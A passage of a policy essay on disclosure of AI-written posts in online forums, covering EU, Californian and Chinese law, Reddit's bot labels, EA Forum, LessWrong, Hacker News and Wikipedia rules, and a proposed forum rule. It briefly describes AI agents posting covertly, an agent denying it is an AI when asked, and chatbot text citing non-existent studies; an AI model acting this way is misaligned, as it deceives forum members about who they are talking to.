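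Suppose the agent writes the same comments, but the hobbyist reads and posts each one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duty to inform people does not apply to output that humans have "properly reviewed and sent" as the main participants in the conversation. It is not enough that they could have reviewed it. The provider must still mark the text in a way that software can detect, but other members see no notice. In California, the posts might now count as the result of a person, in which case the account is not a bot, while the Chinese duty is unchanged.

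| Law | Agent posts by itself | Owner approves each comment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider must build in disclosure; owner has no clear duty | No visible disclosure required |
| California, current law | No duty, unless the owner deceives people to win a sale or a vote | Account may not count as a bot |
| California, failed 2025 bill | Owner must ensure disclosure | Probably no duty, as the bot is not acting autonomously |
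| China | Owner must declare | Owner must declare |

A business that approved each comment would face a stricter test in the EU. Its comments on housing policy could count as text on a matter of public interest. It would then have to label them unless someone with relevant knowledge had examined their substance and checked the facts, and someone whose contact details the public could easily find had taken editorial responsibility. The Zurich researchers' defence that a human had reviewed every comment would probably fail this test, since they were checking for harm. A private person who approves comments without reading them carefully does not have to meet it.

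It is reasonable to argue that AI-written text should be exempt from disclosure when a person has approved it. Someone who reads a comment and decides to post it can answer for it, and a law without this exemption could require a label on any email drafted with AI. But other members cannot see whether the account's owner read the comment, and a moderator who asks has no practical way to check the answer. Approval also does not help readers if the comment describes a landlord who never existed.

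### Reddit's labels and human checks

Platforms can impose duties on private people that the EU and California do not. On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a new policy in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as PPC Land (2026) reported. Accounts that use permitted automation now carry an [App] label. Developers get the label by registering their software, and labels began appearing on account profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

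Huffman told users that when they see the label, "you know you’re interacting with a machine, not a person" (quoted by Social Media Today). The absence of a label is much less informative. Suppose that AI runs 50 of 1,000 accounts and that operators register 30 of the 50. AI then runs 20 of the 970 unlabelled accounts. The labels help, because the chance that an unlabelled account is run by AI is about 2 percent, down from 5 percent before labelling. But those 20 accounts belong to the operators least willing to disclose their use of AI, and readers who take a missing label as proof of a human will trust them more than before.

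Reddit also asks some accounts that show signs of automated posting to verify that a human runs them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that these checks are "rare". Users can respond with a passkey or a face scan on their own device, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. It requires government identity documents only where local law demands them. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), Huffman wanted to confirm that there is "a person behind the account, not who that person is".

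This protects anonymous members, and a private check harms a wrongly suspected person far less than an accusation in a thread. However, the check tests who controls the account, not who writes the comments. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), an article by a small news site, argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed, because a researcher stood behind each one and Reddit's sitewide rules allow people to post AI-written text. It also objects that Reddit checks only accounts it already suspects.

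Both objections are sound, but the article goes further and concludes that a significant share of what people read on Reddit probably comes from someone other than its stated author. Much of its evidence is that sellers offer votes for two cents and old accounts for less than a dollar. These prices show that deception is cheap, but not how common it is. The article also claims that nobody caught the Zurich accounts, although Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them in the first two weeks.

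Reddit has published some results about spam. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, writes that the company's updated systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. Novaknown puts the number of accounts removed daily at about 100,000. These figures don't show how many accounts Reddit tested to see whether they were run by humans, how many failed, or how many of those belonged to real people, all of which are needed to judge the checks.

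Operators also have growing commercial reasons to stay hidden. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands that plant disguised marketing on Reddit in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. Labelling these posts would defeat their purpose. California's law might apply to them, since they aim to sell something, but only if a prosecutor could identify the brand and prove the deception.

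### The EA Forum tries self-disclosure

The Effective Altruism Forum first asked authors to disclose AI text themselves, then replaced their statements with labels based on an AI detector's results.

The EA Forum (2026) presents disclosure as a compromise between a ban and relying on readers' votes alone. A ban would hurt writers who find language models useful. Votes alone would not protect readers' time, because the moderators had seen many posts that looked well made but contained only a few bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. The first version of the policy required authors who had used AI to write their text to say so at the top of the post.

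Authors both over-disclosed and under-disclosed. Some who had not used AI, or had used it only for research, wrote disclosures that the rules did not require. One reader thought the default warning box was scaring people into declaring every kind of use. Some low-effort AI-generated posts opened with a statement that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it, which the moderators called "subtle under-disclosure".

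Misleading statements are a more serious problem than missing ones. An author who says nothing has clearly broken the rule if AI wrote the post. An author who admits to some AI use but claims to have edited the text heavily appears to have complied, and a moderator has to decide how much editing is substantial. Readers who interpret the statement charitably will give the post more attention than it deserves. Honest authors, meanwhile, overstated how much their posts depended on AI.

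Readers also disagreed about what they wanted to know. One objected to reading a sentence about copy-editing at the start of many posts. A moderator replied that a notice further down would come too late to save anyone time. Another reader cared mainly about human contact, and wrote that votes can sort good research from bad but cannot show who wrote the words. Someone else thought the policy required disclosure in the wrong cases, because a person can restate a chatbot's faulty reasoning in their own words without declaring anything, while an author who has carefully checked an AI draft must declare it.

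### Automatic labels

On 3 July 2026 the forum stopped requiring authors to disclose AI use themselves. Its moderators had been privately using the detector Pangram to decide whether posts needed a disclosure, and had found it "remarkably accurate". The site now runs Pangram on new posts and either shows no label or marks them "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the result while drafting, and can dispute it by emailing the moderators or reporting their own post.

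The change stops honesty from putting authors at a disadvantage, because dishonest authors no longer decide what their labels say. It also applies the same test to everyone, whereas members tend to accuse people they disagree with. Readers get the information without anyone having to break a ban on accusations.

A wrong label is a public accusation made with the site's authority. Such errors are probably rare for long posts, since Pangram flagged no human-written English text in the test by Desai and colleagues. The "Partly AI-written" label may be wrong more often, because weaker verdicts are harder to get right. The moderators have given no error rate for their own site, so their praise for the detector is based on their experience of using it.

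The labels also measure wording, not effort. A non-native speaker who asks a model to redraft a carefully argued post may get the same label as someone who typed one line into a chatbot. Self-disclosure at least let the non-native speaker explain. The new policy also doesn't solve the problem of comments, since the announcement concerns posts and detectors are less reliable on short text. Under the forum's older spam rules, moderators can ban someone who feeds popular posts into a model to produce thoughtful-looking replies, but they have to notice first.

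### LessWrong's labelled sections

LessWrong requires authors to put AI-written text in labelled sections within a post. The EA Forum's moderators consider their own policy "a chunk less onerous", but LessWrong's rule gives readers more information because they can see which passages the author wrote. LessWrong also prohibits authors from labelling their own writing as AI-written, so they can't comply by labelling everything.

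A LessWrong moderator has argued that the separation is necessary because wording carries information. A model asked to smooth a person's draft adds qualifications, logical connections and degrees of confidence that the person may never have considered, and a reader who sees "I am fairly sure" wants to know whether the author is fairly sure.

A member who had posted such text replied that hardly anyone pastes in a finished block of AI writing; people draft with AI, then revise and edit by hand, which leaves no boundary to mark. The moderator accepted that the rule prevents people from using AI in this way but thought it worthwhile because the site had received a dozen obviously AI-written posts in the previous 12 hours. Someone who mixes AI text with their own therefore has no easy way to comply honestly, but can appear to comply by saying nothing.

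### What honesty costs

People who voluntarily disclose AI use probably lose some goodwill that they would have kept by saying nothing. Some members of the EA Forum said they would use a disclosure notice to decide what to skip, and one said they probably would not read a post if AI had written half of it. These are only a few people's stated preferences, but participants in the *Blissful (A)Ignorance* experiment also judged the sender of a message much more harshly when told that AI had written it than when told nothing about AI.

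Knowing that a message comes from an AI does not necessarily stop it from persuading people. Participants in Kalla's study knew that they were talking to a chatbot, and an openly persuasive conversation still changed their views. The study did not compare labelled with unlabelled text, so it cannot show how much a label reduces a message's influence. Yu cites an official survey in which 60 percent of Chinese internet users thought labels helped them to recognise AI content, but that survey did not test what people believed after reading a labelled post.

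An invented example shows why the threat of a ban deters some people more than others. Say a comment loses 8 of its 20 readers if its AI use is disclosed, and a regular member banned for hiding AI use would lose 200 readers over the following months. A member who cares only about being read would do better to hide it if the chance of getting caught is below 8 in 200, or 4 percent. An operator who can replace a banned account within a day might lose only 10 readers, and would then do better to hide it unless the chance of getting caught is above 80 percent.

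Even weak enforcement may persuade established members to disclose, while operators with disposable accounts have little reason to. The rule then mostly affects the people who caused the least concern, such as non-native speakers, who lose readers when they admit to using a chatbot, while undisclosed AI agents keep theirs.

Reducing the penalty for honest disclosure would help more than punishing concealment more heavily, at least where operators can easily return. Readers control much of the penalty for disclosure and have legitimate reasons to impose it. Someone who comes to a forum for human company is entitled to skip AI text, and labels are meant to make that possible.

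### A breach without a motive

Supporters of disclosure rules can reply that the rules can be useful even if they don't make everyone honest. To remove a hidden AI account for bad faith, a moderator has to decide what its operator intended, and the operator may have been curious or may have sincerely believed the agent was helping. Under a disclosure rule, the operator's intentions don't matter, because the account breaks the rule if AI wrote its comments and nobody said so.

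When disclosure is required, members can report a missing label without calling anyone a liar, which fits a good-faith rule better than an accusation of trolling does. Wikipedia's block of TomWikiAssist for running without approval showed the advantage of such a rule. Wikipedia editors can similarly delete an image for missing copyright paperwork without doubting the uploader's motives.

A disclosure rule does not help moderators prove that AI wrote a comment. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers outright, so its moderators did not have to prove motive, but they still spent months in dispute with the company over evidence. Like a ban on AI text, a disclosure rule also makes a mistaken report more serious, because the report now alleges misconduct. A person who wrote every word has no easy way to show that they had nothing to disclose.

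The rule is therefore most useful when authorship is revealed by other means, such as an operator's admission, a leftover line from a chatbot or a platform's technical records. When the Zurich researchers wrote to the moderators of r/changemyview, nobody had to debate whether persuading people for research was bad faith, because the community already required members to disclose AI content or banned it. In such cases a clear rule shortens the argument about what to do next, and it may also deter people who care about their standing.

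Readers can also establish authorship by asking. The Commission's guidelines require an AI system to disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, and California's failed bill would have required a truthful answer. But on a forum that bans accusations, a member who writes "Are you an AI?" in a thread may be breaking the rules. The provider's legal duty to build in an honest answer then protects readers only if the moderators allow the question.

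## Rewriting the rules: designs tried and proposed

Some communities have begun to rewrite their rules with AI accounts in mind. Any new design may miss AI accounts, lead to accusations against humans, take up moderators' time, or make members less anonymous. Reducing one of these problems often makes another worse. For example, a forum that demanded passports would miss fewer AI accounts but would lose the members who most need to stay anonymous.

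### Hacker News bans AI editing

Hacker News rejected AI comments for years without a written rule. In 2025 dang explained that the site had never allowed generated comments or bots, but was reluctant to add this to the guidelines because it arguably followed from them already, the technology was changing quickly, and members were coping fairly well. Some members wanted an explicit rule, and in December 2025 one of them asked in *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden* whether to ban pasted chatbot answers, complaining that these got in the way of reading what real people wrote.

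Hacker News's written ban came in March 2026 and covers AI-edited comments as well as generated ones. A thread about it opened by usefulposter, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, reached 1,582 comments in about a day. The site kept its instructions to assume good faith and avoid insinuations, so members probably must not point out when others use AI to edit their comments.

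Much of the argument was about editing. Some people run a comment through ChatGPT to fix their English and don't realise how badly readers will take it. Other members had attacked such people many times, and dang did not want anyone with a disability or worries about their English to suffer for trying to write better. On this reasoning, the ban is mainly a warning to the writer, and the site's existing rules on kindness already cover the readers who attack them.

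One member objected that good AI editing is invisible, so people notice only the bad examples and may punish a well-behaved majority because of them. This is hard to confirm or refute, because nobody can count edits that leave no trace. Another member wondered whether asking an AI for a synonym would count. dang said that most of the site's rules have a lot of grey area and that moderators have to apply this one with care.

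The moderators also have to act on uncertain evidence, because AI comments are inundating the site and members feel strongly about them. In a later exchange, dang told a user that several of their posts had come up as AI-generated, but added that it was "impossible to know for sure". When dang looked into similar cases, most of the people had used something like a grammar checker. They did not think of it as AI editing, but it had left traces of a language model in their text. Dang had hoped to protect these users, but they had broken the rule as written.

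In July 2026 dang described a plan to ask members why they flagged a post, with AI generation as one of the choices. This would help staff combine weak suspicions without anyone voicing them in a thread. It was unclear what members should flag, because the site had no rule against AI-written articles and dang did not yet know whether AI generation would be enough reason to flag an article.

An exchange in the same discussion illustrates what the accusation ban is meant to prevent. One member argued that readers should consider an argument's premises and form, not its author. Another replied politely and at length, then said that the first comment was clearly AI-written and that replying had been a waste of time. The first member denied it. Neither offered evidence that could settle the matter, and anyone reading the thread could see the accusation.

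### Wikipedia bars AI text but not a style

English Wikipedia's editors banned AI-written article text on 20 March 2026. Reports about AI had been overwhelming them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline had barred people only from generating whole new articles. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using AI to generate or rewrite any article text. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some after checking them, as long as the model adds no content. Translation has separate rules.

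The guideline acknowledges that some people naturally write like a language model. Editors need more than stylistic signs to justify sanctions, and should consider whether the text follows the content policies and what else its author has recently written.

An encyclopedia often provides such evidence because its articles cite sources. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes an article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, in which AI-written passages cited real German and French works. The works had little to do with the claims, and the French one was about a different organism. Anyone can check this by reading the sources, whatever they think of the prose. Most comments on a debating forum cite nothing, so moderators there can rarely use this test.

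Volunteers who clean up AI text follow a guide that tells them to talk to a suspected editor first and to ask if they are unsure. They can take unresolved cases to a public noticeboard. Even a very high score from a detector does not justify deleting an article without discussion.

A separate rule for discussion pages, quoted in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026), allows editors to strike out or collapse comments that are "obviously generated (not merely refined)" by AI. Non-native speakers may therefore use a model to check grammar or translate unfamiliar words, as Wikipedia's information page on large language models explains. German Wikipedia is stricter. In February 2026 its editors voted 208 to 108 to ban both AI-generated and AI-edited text, including on discussion pages, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated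 content*.

Even carefully worded rules can be enforced carelessly. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years recounts being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article. The editor's complaints to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and the Wikimedia Foundation had got nowhere. The editor also points to a dispute over an article on Fern Cave, a site important to the Modoc people of California, in which the article's author had to deny four times that they had used AI. Somebody had hidden a trap in the discussion to expose AI-written replies, and it caught nothing. This is one aggrieved person's account, and nobody has counted such cases, but it is hard to see what else the article's author could have done to prove their innocence.

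### From one edit to an editor's record

Checking sources is slow, and someone who has relied on AI for months may leave hundreds of passages to check. By June 2026 English Wikipedia had a second guideline for such cases. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, volunteers may undo the changes of an editor with a history of AI use without reviewing each one, if three conditions hold:

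- Administrators have blocked the editor for AI use, or the editor is inactive, or the editor has disclosed the AI use and agreed to a clean-up, or other editors have reached a consensus at a noticeboard that removal is appropriate.
- If a block is still in force, the editor has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and nobody is appealing or discussing it.
- The changes match, in timing and pattern, other edits that are very likely AI-generated.

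A volunteer who wants to remove a passage usually has to find something wrong with it. Wikipedia's information page already relaxes this requirement when editors are certain or nearly certain that AI wrote the text. Whoever adds or restores the text must then show that it complies with policy. Presumptive removal extends that burden to passages nobody has examined, so evidence about some of an editor's work is enough to remove the rest.

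Anyone may restore a passage, but must first review its content and sources and take responsibility for them. If the editor was an article's only significant contributor, a volunteer can propose deleting the whole article. An uninvolved administrator then checks the conditions and deletes the article if nobody has objected within five days.

Suppose an editor has added 200 passages and each takes 15 minutes to check. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours. If volunteers instead spend five hours checking 20 and find that AI wrote 18, they can estimate that AI wrote about 180 of the 200. Removing everything would also remove about 20 passages that the editor wrote unaided, though the sample is so small that the true number could be as high as 60. Anyone who wants a passage restored would then check it, and the rest would go unchecked.

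Removal implies nothing about the editor's motives, which makes it easier to reconcile with "Assume good faith". Wikipedia's copyright rules already had a similar presumption. The design's weakest point is probably its treatment of inactive editors, meaning those with no more than five article edits in the past 30 days. Someone who left because of a false accusation would count as inactive and would not be there to object. Volunteers should link to a discussion that justifies the removal, which gives absent editors some protection.

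Presumptive removal saves time only after somebody has established that an account has a history of AI use, so it doesn't help with accounts that nobody has caught. A discussion forum would also gain less from it than an encyclopedia, because people consult articles for years, but most readers of a comment have already seen and answered it by the time moderators remove it.

### Charity toward the argument

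Hacker News still asks its members to presume good faith, and neither it nor Wikipedia has said whether members should presume that they are talking to a person. A forum could keep requiring members to answer the strongest plausible reading of a comment, while telling them that they need not assume a human wrote it and may stop replying without giving a reason. The forum would not have to accuse anyone or use moderators' time, and members could stay anonymous. These changes would not identify AI accounts, but members may waste less time on them.

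Some readers doubt that they can judge an argument fairly without knowing its author. In the July discussion on Hacker News, a member who reviews technical documents for work said it was hard to give feedback on AI-written ones, because a mistake may mean that the author does not understand the subject, or that the author does and failed to correct the AI. Another member thought this did not matter, because whoever publishes the text is responsible for its mistakes. That is a good answer when a person is available to take responsibility.

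A rule may also harm honest members. *LLM acceptable use policy* describes a comment as a gift from both its author and its readers, who give because they believe the author tried. If a rule stops readers from believing that, they may read everyone less patiently. A debating forum can probably tolerate this better than a support group, where a reply is valuable largely because someone took the trouble to write it.

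### A question that does not count as an accusation

A forum could also exempt the question "Did AI write any of this?" from its ban on accusations. Some people answer honestly. Wikipedia's information page mentions editors who have created many articles and say, when asked, that the articles are AI-generated. The answer also gives moderators something definite to act on, since a false denial is misconduct whatever the reason.

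A denial is much less informative than an admission. Suppose members question 100 accounts, 30 of them run by AI, and 10 of those 30 admit it. Members have then identified 10 AI accounts. Of the 90 that deny it, 20 are also run by AI, so a denial lowers the probability that an account is run by AI only from 30 percent to about 22 percent.

The larger risk is that members would use the question to accuse people politely. If ten members each ask a stranger whether AI wrote a comment, everyone can see that they suspect it did. Fixed wording helps only a little, because the question is hurtful mainly when others can see it. A private question, sent only once no matter how many members want to ask it, would spare the author most of the embarrassment. But other readers would then learn nothing until a moderator decided.

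### Report routes with deadlines and published results

Members have more reason to accept a ban on accusations if they know what happens to their reports. A forum could promise a decision within a week and publish monthly totals of reports received, reports upheld, reports it could not decide, and decisions reversed on appeal. Leaving out names would protect members' anonymity. Members could also use the totals to check the claim that accusations are usually mistaken, although the totals would include any errors in the moderators' verdicts.

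*Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026), a paper about online age checks, argues that institutions owe wrongly excluded users an explanation and a way to appeal, and that no technical credential can force a platform to provide them. Someone who loses a comment or an account because of a mistaken AI verdict seems to have the same claim.

The main drawback is the time it would take moderators. If members of r/changemyview reported one in every thousand of its roughly 7,000 daily comments as AI-written, moderators would receive about 49 reports a week. At 20 minutes each, that is about 16 hours of volunteer work. A strict deadline could also push moderators to guess, so "cannot tell" has to be an acceptable result.

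### Operators and vouching

A forum that welcomes some AI agents can require each to have a responsible operator, identified by username, as Wikipedia does with approved bots. A label on the agent's account links to the operator, who has to answer complaints. The requirement places no burden on human members, but it misses operators who never apply for approval, such as TomWikiAssist's operator.

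Vouching puts the burden on newcomers instead. An established member has to recommend each new account, and loses standing if the account turns out to be an undisclosed AI. This makes replacement accounts harder to get, and members do part of the moderators' work. But an AI account that is admitted by mistake can vouch for others. If every member may vouch for two newcomers a year, one AI account could become three after one year, nine after two and 27 after three.

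A record of who vouched for whom would let moderators trace such a group. It would also reveal friendships, and removing the whole group could harm an honest person whom one of the AI accounts had recommended. A patient deceiver could also get vouched for. Lasse Collin would presumably have vouched for Jia Tan, who did two years of useful work on XZ Utils before the back door appeared. And people who need a forum because they know nobody in their situation, such as abuse survivors, would have nobody to vouch for them.

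### Personhood credentials

Strangers could prove they are human with a digital credential. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for such a system. First, an issuer, which might be a government, must give each person at most one credential, after a check with an offline step that an AI cannot pass, such as showing a passport. Second, the credential must let its holder use a different pseudonym on each website, so that neither the websites nor the issuer can link one person's accounts.

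If someone rejoined a forum, it would recognise the same pseudonym and could refuse a second account or keep a ban in force without knowing the person's name. This would most hinder operators who rely on disposable accounts. The Zurich team started with 34 accounts, so under a limit of one account per person it would have needed 34 cooperating people.

Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes a version for the EU, which requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet. The wallet shows a person's identity data to a single issuer, and the person's browser receives a limited number of tokens to spend at websites. Its privacy depends on blind signatures, an invention of the cryptographer David Chaum. In a simplified version, with all arithmetic done on remainders after division by a public number N:

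1. The browser picks a random token m and a random number r. It sends the issuer m × rᵉ, where e is public. The issuer cannot work out m from this.
2. The issuer signs by raising the number to a secret power d, chosen so that (rᵉ)ᵈ = r. The result is mᵈ × r.
3. The browser divides by r and keeps mᵈ, which is a valid signature on m.
4. A website checks the signature with the issuer's public numbers. The issuer has never seen m or mᵈ, so it cannot tell whose token this is, even if the website shows it.

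These tokens prove that a person vouches for the visitor but give the site no lasting pseudonym, so a forum could not use them alone to recognise someone it had banned. Porcelli would prefer a pseudonym for each site, but the technology for this is not ready. The tokens also do not hide a visitor's network address.

As with Reddit's human checks, the person behind an account need not write its comments, which is the most important limitation for a forum. Porcelli accepts that a page a person vouches for "may be written by a machine", and the design deliberately allows programs to act within a person's quota. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who hands a verified dating account to an AI agent. People can also rent out their credentials. Porcelli notes that this happened with Idena, a system that verified people by having them take tests at the same time.

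Critics also worry that credentials could exclude people and concentrate power. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document. They warn that governments could deny credentials to dissidents and that an issuer could create fraudulent ones for itself. They recommend several issuers so that no single institution controls access. But if a forum accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open five accounts.

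Biometric systems raise further privacy questions. World, which scans people's irises, says it has verified about 18 million people. *BioBind* (2026) describes two of World's methods for checking that a credential's user is still its owner. One compares faces on the user's phone. The other, a draft design, compares them in a protected part of a cloud server, where the software processes the raw images.

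Making credentials optional would avoid shutting anyone out. Adler and colleagues suggest that AI agents could also use credentials to show that a real person stands behind them, and that agents without one would then look suspicious. This works on a marketplace where every agent is labelled. On a forum, undisclosed agents would be mixed in with humans who had chosen not to get a credential, so those humans would look suspicious too.

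The table compares the designs on the four costs. The entries are rough judgements, because no community has measured all four.

| Design | AI accounts missed | Humans wrongly accused | Moderators' time | Anonymity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation ban without a working report route | Nearly all | Very few | Little | None |
| Ban on AI-edited text | Many | More, including users of grammar tools | High | None |
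| Presumptive removal | All without a known history | Few, but some good work goes too | Saves time | None |
| Private question about authorship | Those that lie | Few in public | Moderate | None |
| Reports with deadlines | Those without evidence beyond style | Few in public | High | Little |
| Vouching | Patient ones | Honest newcomers in a suspect group | Moderate | Some |
| Personhood credentials | Those with a willing human | Few, but some people cannot join | Low after set-up | Depends on the issuer |

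### The case for leaving accusation bans alone

*That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) strengthens the case for keeping accusation bans as they are. The study covers 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. The share of AI accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "AI slop" eventually made up 94 percent of the insults. Older terms such as "shill" and "astroturf" showed no such rise, so people had not just become more suspicious of everything.

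Miklian and Katsos also compared comments that drew an accusation with similar ones that did not. If accusers were recognising an AI-like style, the features that distinguish AI text should have predicted which human comments they accused, but those features did not. The researchers conclude that accusers are mostly policing who belongs in the conversation, and that better detection software would not stop them.

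This test suggests that an innocent member cannot avoid accusations by writing less like a machine. It does not show how many accusations were correct, because it concerns human text. Accusers may also have relied on something outside the prose, such as an account's history. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes an innocent member who faces such accusations, a deaf woman named Campbell who struggled to communicate as a child and came to depend on writing. When she posts on Reddit, people tell her that her thoughts and writing are not her own.

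Supporters of a ban on public accusations can therefore defend it without showing that it exposes any AI accounts. They can argue that accusations also expose few of them, and do considerable harm to people like Campbell. A ban also takes few resources, whereas most alternatives need volunteers or software that a small forum may not have. One Hacker News member wanted the site to go further and forbid calling comments "AI slop", arguing that the resulting disputes distract people far more than the comments do.

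This is a strong argument against accusing people in threads, but it does not apply to private reports or to a member who points out that a cited study does not exist.

### A replacement rule for an imagined forum

Suppose a debating forum has 1,000 active accounts, volunteer moderators, and software that can send members a standard message. It wants to keep threads free of accusations and still learn from its members' suspicions. Its rule might read:

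1. Answer the strongest plausible reading of a comment. You need not assume that a person wrote it, and you may stop replying without giving a reason.
2. Write your own comments. You may use software to correct or translate your words. Put any other AI text in a marked quotation, and make your own argument outside it.
3. AI agents may post only from labelled accounts. Each needs a responsible member, under a username, who answers messages within two days.
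4. Do not accuse anyone in a thread of using AI. Use the "Ask about authorship" button instead. The author will get one private question, however many people ask.
5. Moderators will decide within seven days: a breach, no breach, or cannot tell. They will not penalise anyone on style or a detector score alone. A first breach by a person brings a warning. You will get the reasons, and another moderator will hear any appeal.
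6. Each month the moderators will publish the number of questions, decisions and successful appeals, without names.

The second clause adapts the labelled sections used on LessWrong, where the rest of a post must make sense without any unedited AI text.

Ana posts a formal, well-organised argument about rent control, and three readers press the button. She receives one message and replies that she wrote the comment in Portuguese and had software translate it, which the rule allows. The moderators find similar arguments in her earlier comments and record no breach, and nobody in the thread learns that she was asked. On Hacker News, the same translation might have counted as AI editing. If the software also added a qualification that Ana never intended, she has gone beyond translation without knowing it, and the moderators have to decide how much that matters.

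In the same thread, Ben posts 400 words from a chatbot as his own. A reader checks a study it cites and finds that the study does not exist. The reader may say so publicly, since the remark is about the study, and may also press the button. If Ben admits what he did, he gets a warning, moves the text into a marked quotation and adds an argument of his own. If he claims that he wrote the text himself and got the reference wrong, the moderators may have to record that they cannot tell who wrote it, because people invent references too.

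The third account belongs to an AI agent that argues about housing all day under an ordinary username. If it admits to being an AI when asked, the moderators suspend it for posting without a label, whatever its operator intended, until a responsible member registers it. If it denies being an AI, they need evidence to suspend it, such as incompatible life stories or a platform's technical records. Without such evidence, the agent stays, though its human opponents can leave the argument whenever they like.

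Some invented figures show how much the rule might achieve. Suppose hidden agents run 50 of the forum's 1,000 accounts, and in one month members ask about 30 of those accounts and 38 of the 950 humans. Ten agents admit to being AI, and moderators find good evidence against another five, so the forum exposes 15 agents and misses 35. At 20 minutes each, the 68 cases take about 23 hours. All 38 humans have to answer an unwelcome question, but in private, and perhaps one receives a warning by mistake. With open accusations, all 38 might have been accused in front of other members.

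The rule fails in other ways too. Members can use the button to report people whose politics they dislike, and the one-question limit makes this less distressing but doesn't reduce the moderators' work. Suspended operators can open new accounts, and only vouching or credentials would make that harder. If volunteers keep missing the seven-day deadline, the forum will again have a ban on accusations and no working way to report suspicions.

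The monthly figures would not show how often the moderators are wrong. Moderators could estimate how often they mistake human writing for AI writing by mixing comments from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, with dates and names removed, into the cases they judge. People wrote nearly all of those comments, so moderators would almost always be wrong to judge one AI-written. The test would not show how many AI accounts they miss.
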